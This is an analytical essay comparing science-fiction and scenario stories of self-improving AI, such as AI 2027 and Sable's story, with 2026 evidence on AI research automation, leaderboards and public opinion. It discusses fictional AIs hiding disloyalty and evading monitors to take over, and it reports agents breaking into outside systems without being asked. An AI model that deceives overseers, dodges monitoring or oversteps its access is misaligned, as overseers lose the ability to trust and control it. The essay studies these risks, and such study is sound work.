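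The earlier calculation about when to build a successor helps explain why these AIs behave differently. An AI should gamble on a successor if it expects to do badly without one. Clippy thinks people are already hunting it, so it has little to lose. Agent-4 can't keep things as they are either, because OpenBrain will replace it whether it helps or not. Sable is hidden and doing well, so even a moderate chance of an unfaithful successor is a good reason to wait. People might build a rival while it waits, but Sable can try to prevent that.

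El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, say that the book's reasoning "mirrors that of AI 2027". They object that the book neglects technical limits, since no existing design shows autonomous self-improvement. The objection is reasonable for the last part of Sable's story but not for most of it. Sable gains its advantage mainly through copying, persuasion and patience, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't need an intelligence explosion until the contest is nearly over.

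### What the scenarios changed

Colossus sits inside a mountain, and the humanoids have one brain on Wing IV, so each could be attacked in a single place. An AI that runs as thousands of copies in ordinary data centres has no single place to attack, and it can grow by taking over existing computers without building anything. Skynet had spread across many computers by *Terminator 3*, but the scenario writers pay much more attention to what an AI's copies do together and whether they agree.

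The newer AIs also hide their disloyalty. Colossus announces its demands as soon as it has any because it already controls the missiles, but Agent-4 and Sable begin under the control of people who can retrain or delete them, so they have good reason to behave well even if they are disloyal. These plots are harder to check against reality because a loyal AI would behave well too. *AI 2027* is better than most here, because the noise test and readable reasoning could in principle be used to tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one.

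Competition now leads characters to take the risks that they took out of foolishness or pride in much older fiction. OpenBrain's leaders hear a serious warning from their own experts but continue because they think stopping would hand the future to China. Jones also wrote about rival superpowers, but his governments lose control as soon as their machines are running, before rivalry can affect a decision to stop.

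Like earlier fiction, the scenarios feature a leading system. Prometheus, Clippy and Sable have no equal for most of their stories, and OpenBrain starts with a lead of three to nine months over other companies. The scenarios also include a decisive moment, such as a Friday in Tegmark's tale, one night's training in Branwen's, or a single committee vote, though real institutions seldom settle anything so cleanly. The American and Chinese AIs merge to manage humanity together, as Colossus and Guardian do in the 1966 novel *Colossus*.

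Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has since reconsidered the idea of a single leading company. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) observes that several companies were close together at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. A company whose AI looks suspicious may now have other capable AIs to check it with, but it also has less time to spare.

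### How AI 2027 has fared

Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Its title has also caused much confusion. When the project began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do all human work, meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after then. By publication, his median was somewhat later. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians were later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have most of its probability spread thinly over later years.

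The model behind the dates has changed too. It extrapolates the length of the coding tasks that AIs can complete, and in its faster version each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In June 2025 the blogger titotal pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date almost regardless of how capable AIs are at the start, and that a published graph didn't show the model's output. The forecasters made the model's median a year and a half later in July and replaced the graph in December. They still considered it a serious possibility that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027.

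Early in 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded its predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had gone at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the events it described were on schedule. *AI 2027* allows 32 months from its publication to superintelligence in December 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace it would take 49 months, until about May 2029. This is only a rough guide, since most of the scenario's speed comes after the AIs start doing the research, and results from 2025 can't test that part.

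Lifland also says that the forecasts and the story were less closely connected than readers might assume. The plot used the estimates of computing power directly. The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the events by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so they affected the spacing of some milestones but mostly served to explain the writers' reasoning.

Taylor Gordon Lunt thought the predictions in *AI 2027* were "way off" and published his own in *My AI Predictions for 2027* so that people could hold him to them. Max Harms writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the race ending is the only realistic one and that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Lifland largely accepts Harms's criticism. The group tried to write a good ending that would still work if alignment took much longer than a few months, but they couldn't make its politics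 believable, so they published one in which humanity is luckier than it deserves to be.

In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think people should do. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance, so superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the world is still "on track for this really scary status quo", and that the change should take perhaps a decade instead of one year. So the group still has its main worry, despite the slower progress of 2025.

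### The trouble with vivid detail

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing but never more probable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher estimates, although every future that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

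A long scenario invites this mistake at every step. Suppose that a story needs ten things to happen and that each has an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. Every step looks likely, but the chance of the whole chain is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

Bostrom describes a related tendency, *good-story bias*, in which people judge a future likely because it makes a good plot. Both tendencies could affect how likely *AI 2027* seems, especially since Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging.

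Lifland doesn't claim that the details are likely. His group tried to choose the most probable answers to the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's role, and filled in the rest because a vague story would be less useful. He also thinks that *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events. He explains that if some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over 30 months is about 60 per cent.

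The better defence is that many different chains of events could lead to the same outcome. Consensus-1 uses biological weapons, but Lifland thinks the outcome is overdetermined once everybody depends on misaligned AIs. If there were five independent routes to disaster, each with an 11 per cent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44 per cent. But the routes in these scenarios aren't independent, because most of them need AIs that can take over AI research. If that has only a 20 per cent chance of happening, the routes that depend on it have a combined chance of at most 20 per cent, however many there are.

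It therefore makes more sense to argue about that premise than about the bioweapons or the vote. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman doubts it in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He accepts that some systems already improve parts of their own software, but says this is far from a process that sustains itself without people. He compares it to trying to make life in a laboratory, where chemists can produce many of the components of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what target a machine could optimise to discover calculus or quantum mechanics, since those discoveries posed new questions rather than giving better answers to existing ones.

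The comparison with life isn't quite fair to *AI 2027*, where nobody has to assemble a self-sustaining process from separate parts. OpenBrain already has a working research programme, and the AIs gradually take over people's jobs in it. Klainerman's question about new concepts is harder to answer. Agent-1 to Agent-3 mostly do familiar kinds of research faster, which doesn't require anything like the invention of calculus. But Agent-5 is arguably a completely new kind of AI, and Agent-4 has only a couple of months to invent the science needed to build it. A reader could accept every earlier step and still think the AIs would stall there.

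## How the stories' assumptions compare with AI development in 2026

Klainerman doubts that machines can take over research. The usual plot assumes that they can and makes five other assumptions: one machine is ahead of all the others, it crosses some threshold suddenly, people drop out of the work, better software is enough without better hardware, and everything the machine makes shares its purpose. Storytellers have good reasons for these five assumptions, but the reasons concern storytelling and don't help a reader judge whether the assumptions hold for real AI.

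Much of the evidence about real AI comes from the companies that build it. They know their own work best, but they also gain from looking advanced or careful, and outsiders can rarely check their figures.

### One machine leads

With a single machine, one character can represent the whole threat. Forbin can argue with Colossus, and the audience has only one set of motives to learn. A dozen machines of nearly equal ability would take much longer to explain, and their dealings with each other would take up much of the plot.

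In reality, the leading AI model changes every few weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

Counting models exaggerates how often the leading company changes. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Epoch also counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. In its table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro leads with 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, a difference far inside the margin of error. Because Epoch dates each lead from a model's release, a machine that its makers kept secret,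 like Tegmark's Prometheus, wouldn't appear in the record.

Other rankings also show a close race. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, compared models using a chess-style rating based on people's votes for which of two answers they prefer. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, which means that people would prefer the first-place model's answer to the fourth's about 53 per cent of the time. When the testing company Artificial Analysis updated its index in early September, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place.

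A close race now may not stay close, because a lead of a few weeks matters more when progress is faster. In *AI 2027*, progress eventually runs about 25 times as fast as normal, so a seven-week lead would equal more than three years of ordinary progress. One machine could therefore still pull away, but only if progress accelerated sharply and its rivals didn't accelerate too before it had done something decisive.

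### It crosses a threshold suddenly

A sudden threshold gives a story a dramatic scene, which would be hard to get from a gradual change such as an index rising by about a point a month. Dwar Ev throws a switch, and Skynet becomes self-aware on a particular day in August.

The best score on Epoch's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a rate of about 16 points a year. Several models took the lead along the way, and none beat the previous best by more than about 3.4 points.

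This is evidence against a sudden jump in general ability during those months, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. In Heinlein's novel, a graph of the number of Mike's artificial neurons would have shown only the usual rise on the day he woke up. An average of 50 tests could also rise steadily while one important ability, such as designing a better AI, arrived quickly. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds tests and models, so past scores shift slightly.

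METR, which evaluates AI systems, instead estimates how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails more than half the time. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* gives a figure of 2 hours 42 minutes for an OpenAI model in November 2025, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a 2026 METR estimate of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

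METR's present tasks can measure only up to about 16 hours, so although the result looks like the kind of leap a storyteller wants, nobody knows how far beyond 16 hours the model can go. If a model did cross an important threshold this year, METR's result would show only that it had passed 16 hours. The problem is general, since Stanford HAI finds that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy within months.

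A 16-hour horizon is also less impressive for a machine that has to work alone, because it means succeeding at tasks of that length only about half the time. If a plan needs ten such tasks and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, all ten will succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A machine that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do much better, but we can't tell from the horizon alone whether a machine can do this.

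### No human takes part

Leaving people out lets the plot move at the machine's speed. The Night of Miracles would have been much slower if Lawrence needed to approve each new crystal. Leaving people out also makes the machine responsible for everything that happens afterwards.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on AI's role in building AI at a real laboratory. In September 2026 it rated its own AI research on a scale developed by Epoch. The table is based on Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, with the first two shares calculated from the article's totals.

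| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with little or no help from AI | Under 10% |
| AL3 | AI does large parts under close human direction | About two thirds |
| AL4 | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, solves it and puts the solution to use alone | None |

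The share at AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", was below 1 per cent in February. That is a very fast change, but all these figures are the company's own. It calculated them from internal records, such as messages between staff, and used its own models to make the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. They may be able to check the figures properly.

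Even if the 26 per cent is accurate, it doesn't tell us how much faster the research goes. If AI does a fraction *f* of a job *s* times as fast as people would, and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole job goes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. When *f* is 0.26, this never reaches 1.36, however large *s* becomes. The real gain could well be higher, since AI also helps with most of the remaining work. But for research to go 100 times as fast, people could keep no more than 1 per cent of the work at their own pace. This relationship is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic says it has already run into it. As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, Claude writes so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck.

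In a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It works under human direction, and people still set the priorities.

Studies of what AI can do without such direction have had mixed results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra of four attempts at autonomous research. It found weaknesses both in taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and in carrying the ideas out. A 2025 study by Si and colleagues, however, found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. Four attempts can't establish much, and the companies have released better models since. Still, the weakness in taste fits OpenAI's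 statement that its intern needs someone else to choose the problem and define it well.

Judgement of this kind may also be improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Its models from 2025 made the better choice 50 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. These figures also come from Anthropic itself, and choosing well between next steps is easier than coming up with the idea for a research programme.

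The evidence from 2026 is against the assumption that no human takes part, but this is only partly reassuring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objects that an argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooks the possibility of a large acceleration before research is fully automated. Fiction tends to treat the moment when people drop out as the start of the danger, but people could still be approving everything when they lose the ability to understand what they approve, as HARLIE's directors were with their 34 miles of printout.

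### Software is enough

In a story, a machine that only needs to rewrite its own program can change overnight in a single room. Chip factories take years to build, employ thousands of people and offer little drama, so writers have good reason to leave them out.

Even research on software needs a lot of hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite an outside estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and nearly all the rest for experiments. A machine that thought of a thousand improvements in an afternoon would still need chips to test which of them worked.

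Those chips have been getting more plentiful very quickly. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so past progress in software took place while hardware was growing fast as well. It's hard to know how well software would have done without this, because some improvements seem to help only when a model is very large. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

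*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is the computing power that trains it. If *A* and *T* are both 10, *C* is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because the smaller of the two numbers is still 10. Doubling *T* as well raises *C* to 400. In a world like this, a brilliant program on a fixed set of computers would soon get stuck.

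The real world is probably less strict, but hardware can run short for several reasons. Data centres need power, money and neighbours who will tolerate them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic considers a future in which shortages of chips or energy slow progress, but thinks it unlikely because the trend shows no sign of flattening yet. This isn't a very strong reason, since a shortage doesn't affect the trend until it happens.

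A capable AI can also fund its own expansion by earning money that its owners spend on more chips, which they use to produce a better AI. But this process depends on customers, builders and electricity companies, so it is slower than rewriting a program and involves far more people. It is much more like the early part of *Universal Paperclips*, where the AI sells paperclips and buys wire, than Prime Intellect's twenty minutes with a block of silicon.

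### Does the loop keep itself going?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether AI research has reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, their term for AI progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and all other outside inputs stay fixed. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time.

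They calculate it by following one extra point on Epoch's index around the loop:

1. The more capable AI raises the effective amount of research by some fraction *x*.
2. More research produces better algorithms. Algorithms have recently tripled in efficiency each year while research effort has roughly tripled too, so a given percentage increase in research brings about the same percentage increase in efficiency.
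3. Better algorithms raise the index. Data on past models suggest a gain of about 6.5 points for each unit on the natural-log scale, or about 4.5 points for every doubling of efficiency.

One extra point therefore leads to about 6.5*x* further points, and the loop keeps itself going if

6.5*x* > 1,

which means that *x* has to be above about 0.15. Each point on the index would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

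Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain per index point from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

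With *x* at 0.09, each extra point leads to roughly 0.6 of another, which leads to 0.36 of another, and so on. In simplified terms, the total levels off at about two and a half points, including the first. The 0.6 corresponds to *r* in the discussion of Good's argument, where repeated gains reach a ceiling if *r* is less than 1. On this estimate, AI is amplifying human progress but can't yet keep the acceleration going without more people and chips.

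The estimate is very rough, and some of the possible errors would make it too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and METR has found that people answer such surveys unreliably. If the real gain was twofold, *x* would be about 0.04. The fourfold figure also comes from the documentation for Mythos Preview, a different model from Opus 4.8.

Other uncertainties suggest that the loop may be closer to sustaining itself. The 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the latest points may be worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold could also be lower than 15 per cent. If a 10 per cent increase in research brought a 15 per cent increase in efficiency instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about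 10 per cent, just above the present estimate. So the loop doesn't seem to sustain itself yet, but the margin is too small and uncertain to rely on.

Reaching the threshold might also produce less than the stories suggest. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with AI improving rapidly at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but more slowly at everything else. Fictional machines usually improve at everything together, as Good's definition requires. The acceleration might also be short, because some improvements have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of what its chips can do can become at most twice as efficient at using them.

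Klainerman's essay is slightly newer, from October 2026. His doubts extend even to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which can find better algorithms, including some that help to train the language model it runs on. His argument is qualitative, so it can't be compared directly with the 15 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is much more confident, and in May 2026 he gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without help.

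### Everything it makes shares one purpose

Giving all the machines the same goal lets a writer explain an entire army with one motive. It also makes exceptions more dramatic, such as a reprogrammed terminator that fights for the humans.

Real laboratories now run large populations of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Anthropic says that about 30,000 were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Many are presumably copies of the same few models, so they probably behave similarly. But people give them different tasks, and an agent fixing a data pipeline has no particular reason to monitor what other agents are doing.

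AI agents can cooperate when they have the same task. Klainerman reports OpenAI's claim that as many as 10,000 agents worked together on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If the claim is right, it is good evidence that a large group can pursue a clearly defined goal, but not that the group would still share a goal after solving the problem.

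In several incidents during 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems although nobody had asked them to. In the largest of these, many agents joined the attack while many others did not. This resembled the stories in that a group of machines acted together for a purpose their developers hadn't chosen, but the agents weren't much like Skynet's machines because they divided over whether to take part.

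Anthropic's monitoring figures give some idea of how often agents try something they shouldn't. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system looks for problems that develop gradually or across several agents. It flags around 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and about 50 reach a person.

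These numbers don't measure loyalty, because many of the blocked actions may have been mistakes, and an agent that wanted to deceive the company, like Agent-4, would avoid actions the software was likely to block. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6 per cent of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. The share was 12 per cent for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

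Much less public evidence exists on this assumption than on the others, because companies have only recently begun running agents in such numbers. HEPHAESTUS, which harms GAIA's plan by sticking to its own part, may be a better guide than the humanoids. An agent that breaks into another company's computers to do well on a test has much the same fault.

### Why a good plot is weak evidence

Bostrom described good-story bias in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Much of what people hear about the future is fiction, so futures that make good stories feel familiar, and people can easily mistake familiarity for likelihood. He points out that few films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning or replacement. Such an extinction might be far more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would make a less entertaining film.

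All five assumptions are exposed to this bias, because each of them makes the plot simpler or faster. A little probability theory helps to show what follows. To update a belief on new evidence, we multiply its odds by

(chance of seeing the evidence if the belief is true) / (chance of seeing it if the belief is false).

Many stories contain a sudden awakening. Writers would use one whether or not real AI will cross a threshold suddenly, because it makes a good scene. The stories are about equally likely in either case, so they should not change the odds that real AI will do so, however many there are.

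Yudkowsky made a related complaint in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He objected to people who cite *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* in discussions of AI as if the events in them had happened. A novelist has to choose one version of every event, such as whether the hero carries a sword or a crowbar, whereas an honest forecast has to keep both possibilities open and weigh how likely each is. People who disagree with *The Terminator* but start from it and adjust, perhaps by making Skynet less hostile, still end up with a similar future, and futures that no film has shown never enter the discussion.

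The warning applies to Yudkowsky's own story about Sable, which can make his argument clearer but can't add to the evidence for it. It also applies to people who think the danger is imaginary. Eden complains that critics of serious work on superintelligence often attack the plots of films instead, and sometimes attribute those plots to researchers who have rejected them. The ratio is about 1 in this case too, so a bad film's use of an idea is no reason to believe or dismiss it.

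### A mind above the writer's own

Superintelligence is also hard to write about. Vinge recalled that he once tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John W. Campbell, who wrote "The Last Evolution", rejected it and told Vinge that no one could write such a story.

Writing a superintelligence's plans is like predicting a chess champion's moves. A weak player can be sure of losing to the champion but can't say how, because anyone who could work out the champion's moves would play just as well. A writer can likewise state that a superintelligence wins, but any winning plan the book describes in detail is one a human thought of.

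Writers have found several ways around this. Lem's Golem explains itself for as long as people can follow and then stops talking. Colossus and Guardian exchange mathematics that the audience never sees. Brown leaves out the plan and simply gives his machine control of lightning. In other stories, including *Terminator 2*, the machine makes mistakes that an alert person can exploit, so it is less intelligent than it is supposed to be.

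These stories can distort a reader's expectations in both directions. A machine whose plans come from a human author will seem easier to outwit than a real superintelligence would be. But if the author doesn't have to explain the machine's methods, it may do things that no amount of intelligence would make possible. The reader can't tell from the story which error is larger.

### Metaphor and exploration

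One objection to comparing these stories with real AI is that it misunderstands what science fiction is for. Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies the genre, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction* that science fiction is drama for human audiences, not a way of assessing technology, so writers make machines humanlike or autonomous because the drama needs it, whatever the technology can do. She thinks we should read AI in fiction mainly as a metaphor for the human condition and for political questions, and that taking it literally distracts people from how governments and companies already use AI to watch, score and discriminate against people.

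Many of these stories work well as fables, like *Animal Farm*. Williamson uses the humanoids to show what happens to people when someone else does everything for them. The story doesn't depend on whether anything like Wing IV could exist, so checking the humanoids against Epoch's index would miss its point.

It works less well for a writer like Jones, who reasons carefully about why a government might build a deterrent that nobody can switch off. Hermann's contrast between autonomous machines in fiction and real harms from human institutions also seems less sharp than it did when she published it in 2021, because by 2026 companies were reporting actions their agents had taken without permission.

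The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, defends fiction as a way of exploring possibilities. A story can do this without being likely. For example, *Colossus* is a useful reply to the claim that an AI with a good goal can't do much harm, because it describes a good goal that leaves out freedom. The reader can check that reasoning without believing the story is likely. Yudkowsky's complaint doesn't apply to this use of fiction, since the story serves as an argument rather than evidence.

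Writers favor dramatic premises, so they have explored futures with one machine and a sudden awakening much more thoroughly than futures in which several companies stay within a few weeks of each other's progress and tired engineers review code. Readers who want to know what could go wrong in the second kind of future will find fewer stories to help them.

### An informal scorecard

*Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) scores stories on how closely they match real AI development. It gives each story up to five points for each of fifteen features, such as learning from large amounts of data, uneven abilities and the way companies sell the product. These are the top five stories, with their overall scores out of 100.

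| Work | Score | What it gets right, in Yu's view | Points for research discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Chiang, *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) | 65 | The long work of teaching, maintaining and selling AIs | 0 |
| Ken Liu, "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (2020) | 62 | An AI that learns from a large body of human writing | 0 |
| Kim Stanley Robinson, *Aurora* (2015) | 61 | A ship's AI that learns to tell a story from one person's criticism | 0 |
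| Robert Heinlein, *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) | 61 | Great ability next to odd gaps, and learning from human judgements | 0 |
| William Hertling, *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | 60 | A program for writing persuasive emails that gathers computing power | 0 |

None of the top five scores any points in the last column, for machines that make discoveries. By 2026, however, laboratories were reporting new mathematics from their models and measuring how much of their own research AI was leading. Campbell's and Asimov's machines do research and design their successors, but neither writer is in the top five.

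Yu's scores are one person's judgement, and he chose the features after seeing how things turned out. His list also rewards stories about AI as a product that people use every day, which would lower the score of a story set ten trillion years from now, however well it described machine research. He agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts, so he doesn't treat a low score as a failure.

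Heinlein's novel is the only one of the five in which a machine becomes conscious by crossing a threshold, and Yu doesn't give it much credit for that. He is more impressed by a scene in which the machine, Mike, tries to learn what is funny. Mike has a file of more than eleven thousand jokes, and his technician sorts some of them into categories so that Mike can work out the rule. Wyoh grades the same jokes separately. When the two humans disagree, Mike tends to side with Wyoh, and Yu wonders whether Mike is just telling his newest judge what she wants to hear.

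## What audiences believe, and what the stories do to belief

Yu compares stories with real machines, which doesn't show whether the inaccurate stories have misled anyone. Many films assume a sudden takeoff, and many people are afraid of AI. But people can fear AI without expecting a sudden takeoff, and their fear may not come from films. We know a fair amount from surveys about what people believe, but there is much less evidence on whether fiction made them believe it.

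### Four hopes and four fears

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal produced the best-known classification of stories about AI. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they draw on 300 fictional and non-fictional works and find four hopes, each with a matching fear. Stories about an AI that creates other AIs illustrate all four.

| Hope | Matching fear | A story that moves from one to the other |
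|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity | Prime Intellect abolishes death, and Caroline stops considering herself human |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant | The humanoids do everything, and Underhill has nothing left to do |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | In *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with an operating system, which outgrows him |
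| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | America builds Colossus to deter its enemy, and Colossus takes over both countries |

Cave and Dihal think control connects the hope and the fear in each pair. People hope for an AI that gives them power over their enemies, but that AI becomes a threat when they don't control it.

The classification is about what people might gain or lose, so it doesn't address how quickly this happens or whether one AI builds the others. A person could have all four fears without ever having thought about recursive self-improvement.

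Mainstream films seem to share a turning point. *Life, but not as we know it* (Goode, 2018) discusses a selection of them and finds a common moment of rupture, when machine intelligence takes on a momentum of its own. The rupture is mostly a change in who is in control. In *2001*, HAL becomes dangerous without becoming any cleverer, so a viewer could learn from the film to expect a sudden betrayal but not a sudden increase in ability.

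For *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan described the four hopes and four fears to a nationally representative sample of 1,078 members of the British public. The stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. Only two of the eight descriptions, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern.

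In the survey, about 42 per cent of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. Films may be the source of this idea, but people also see robots in factories and toy shops, and newspapers often illustrate articles about AI with pictures of robots. The survey can show that an idea is familiar, but not where people got it.

### Fear of losing control

In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 63 per cent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to grow too advanced for people to control, and 53 per cent thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85 per cent found them at least somewhat helpful.

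In a more recent American poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* in September 2026, most respondents worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. On the whole, respondents wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should wait until such AI was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. These answers are about what people want, and someone who thinks superhuman AI is impossible could still favour banning it.

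These questions don't cover how soon the danger would arrive or how the AI would get its power. Of the 63 per cent who expect to lose control, some may imagine an AI that creates others, like Skynet, and some a tangle of ordinary programs that nobody understands. Others may not imagine anything in particular, since people can agree that an outcome is likely without picturing how it would happen.

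The 53 per cent figure also doesn't measure how much danger the public perceives, because "somewhat likely" could mean a 20 per cent chance to one person and a 70 per cent chance to another. Asking for numbers doesn't solve the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. The answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, and people gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for other improbable events.

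### The public expects slower progress than the experts

If films had taught people to expect a sudden takeoff, the public might predict faster progress than experts do. The best available comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026. The institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about METR's time horizon for software tasks. It used a stricter version of the measure, which requires AI to succeed 80 per cent of the time instead of half the time.

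When the survey began, the longest such horizon was 1.5 hours. The panel predicted the longest horizon by the end of 2026 and the year in which AI would reach eight hours. From the two medians for each group, we can work out how long the group expects each doubling to take after 2026. If the horizon grows from *h* to 8 hours in *t* years, the average doubling time is

*t*/log₂(8/*h*).

The last column takes the middle of the predicted year as the date for eight hours.

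| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | About 7.4 years |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 2.8 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 1.3 years |

All three groups expected the horizon to at least double in the remaining eight months of 2026 and then to grow more slowly. The public expected by far the largest slowdown. In a takeoff driven by recursive self-improvement, each doubling would take less time than the last, so the typical member of the public seems to expect something close to the opposite. The calculation is rough because the two medians may not come from the same people.

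The public's prediction for 2026 had already proved too low by the time the survey closed. On 8 May METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, slightly longer than the public had predicted for the whole year.

The public also expected AI to matter less than experts and superforecasters did. The institute used a scale of technological importance by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts expected AI to reach 8.06 by 2040, superforecasters 7.89 and the public 7.25. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had raised their average by 0.39 and the public by only 0.07.

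This is good evidence against the simple claim that fiction has made the public overestimate the speed of AI progress. It's weaker evidence that fiction has no effect on these expectations, because the comparison doesn't separate people who watch science fiction from people who don't. Experts and superforecasters have presumably seen *The Terminator* too, and the public might have expected even slower progress without such films.

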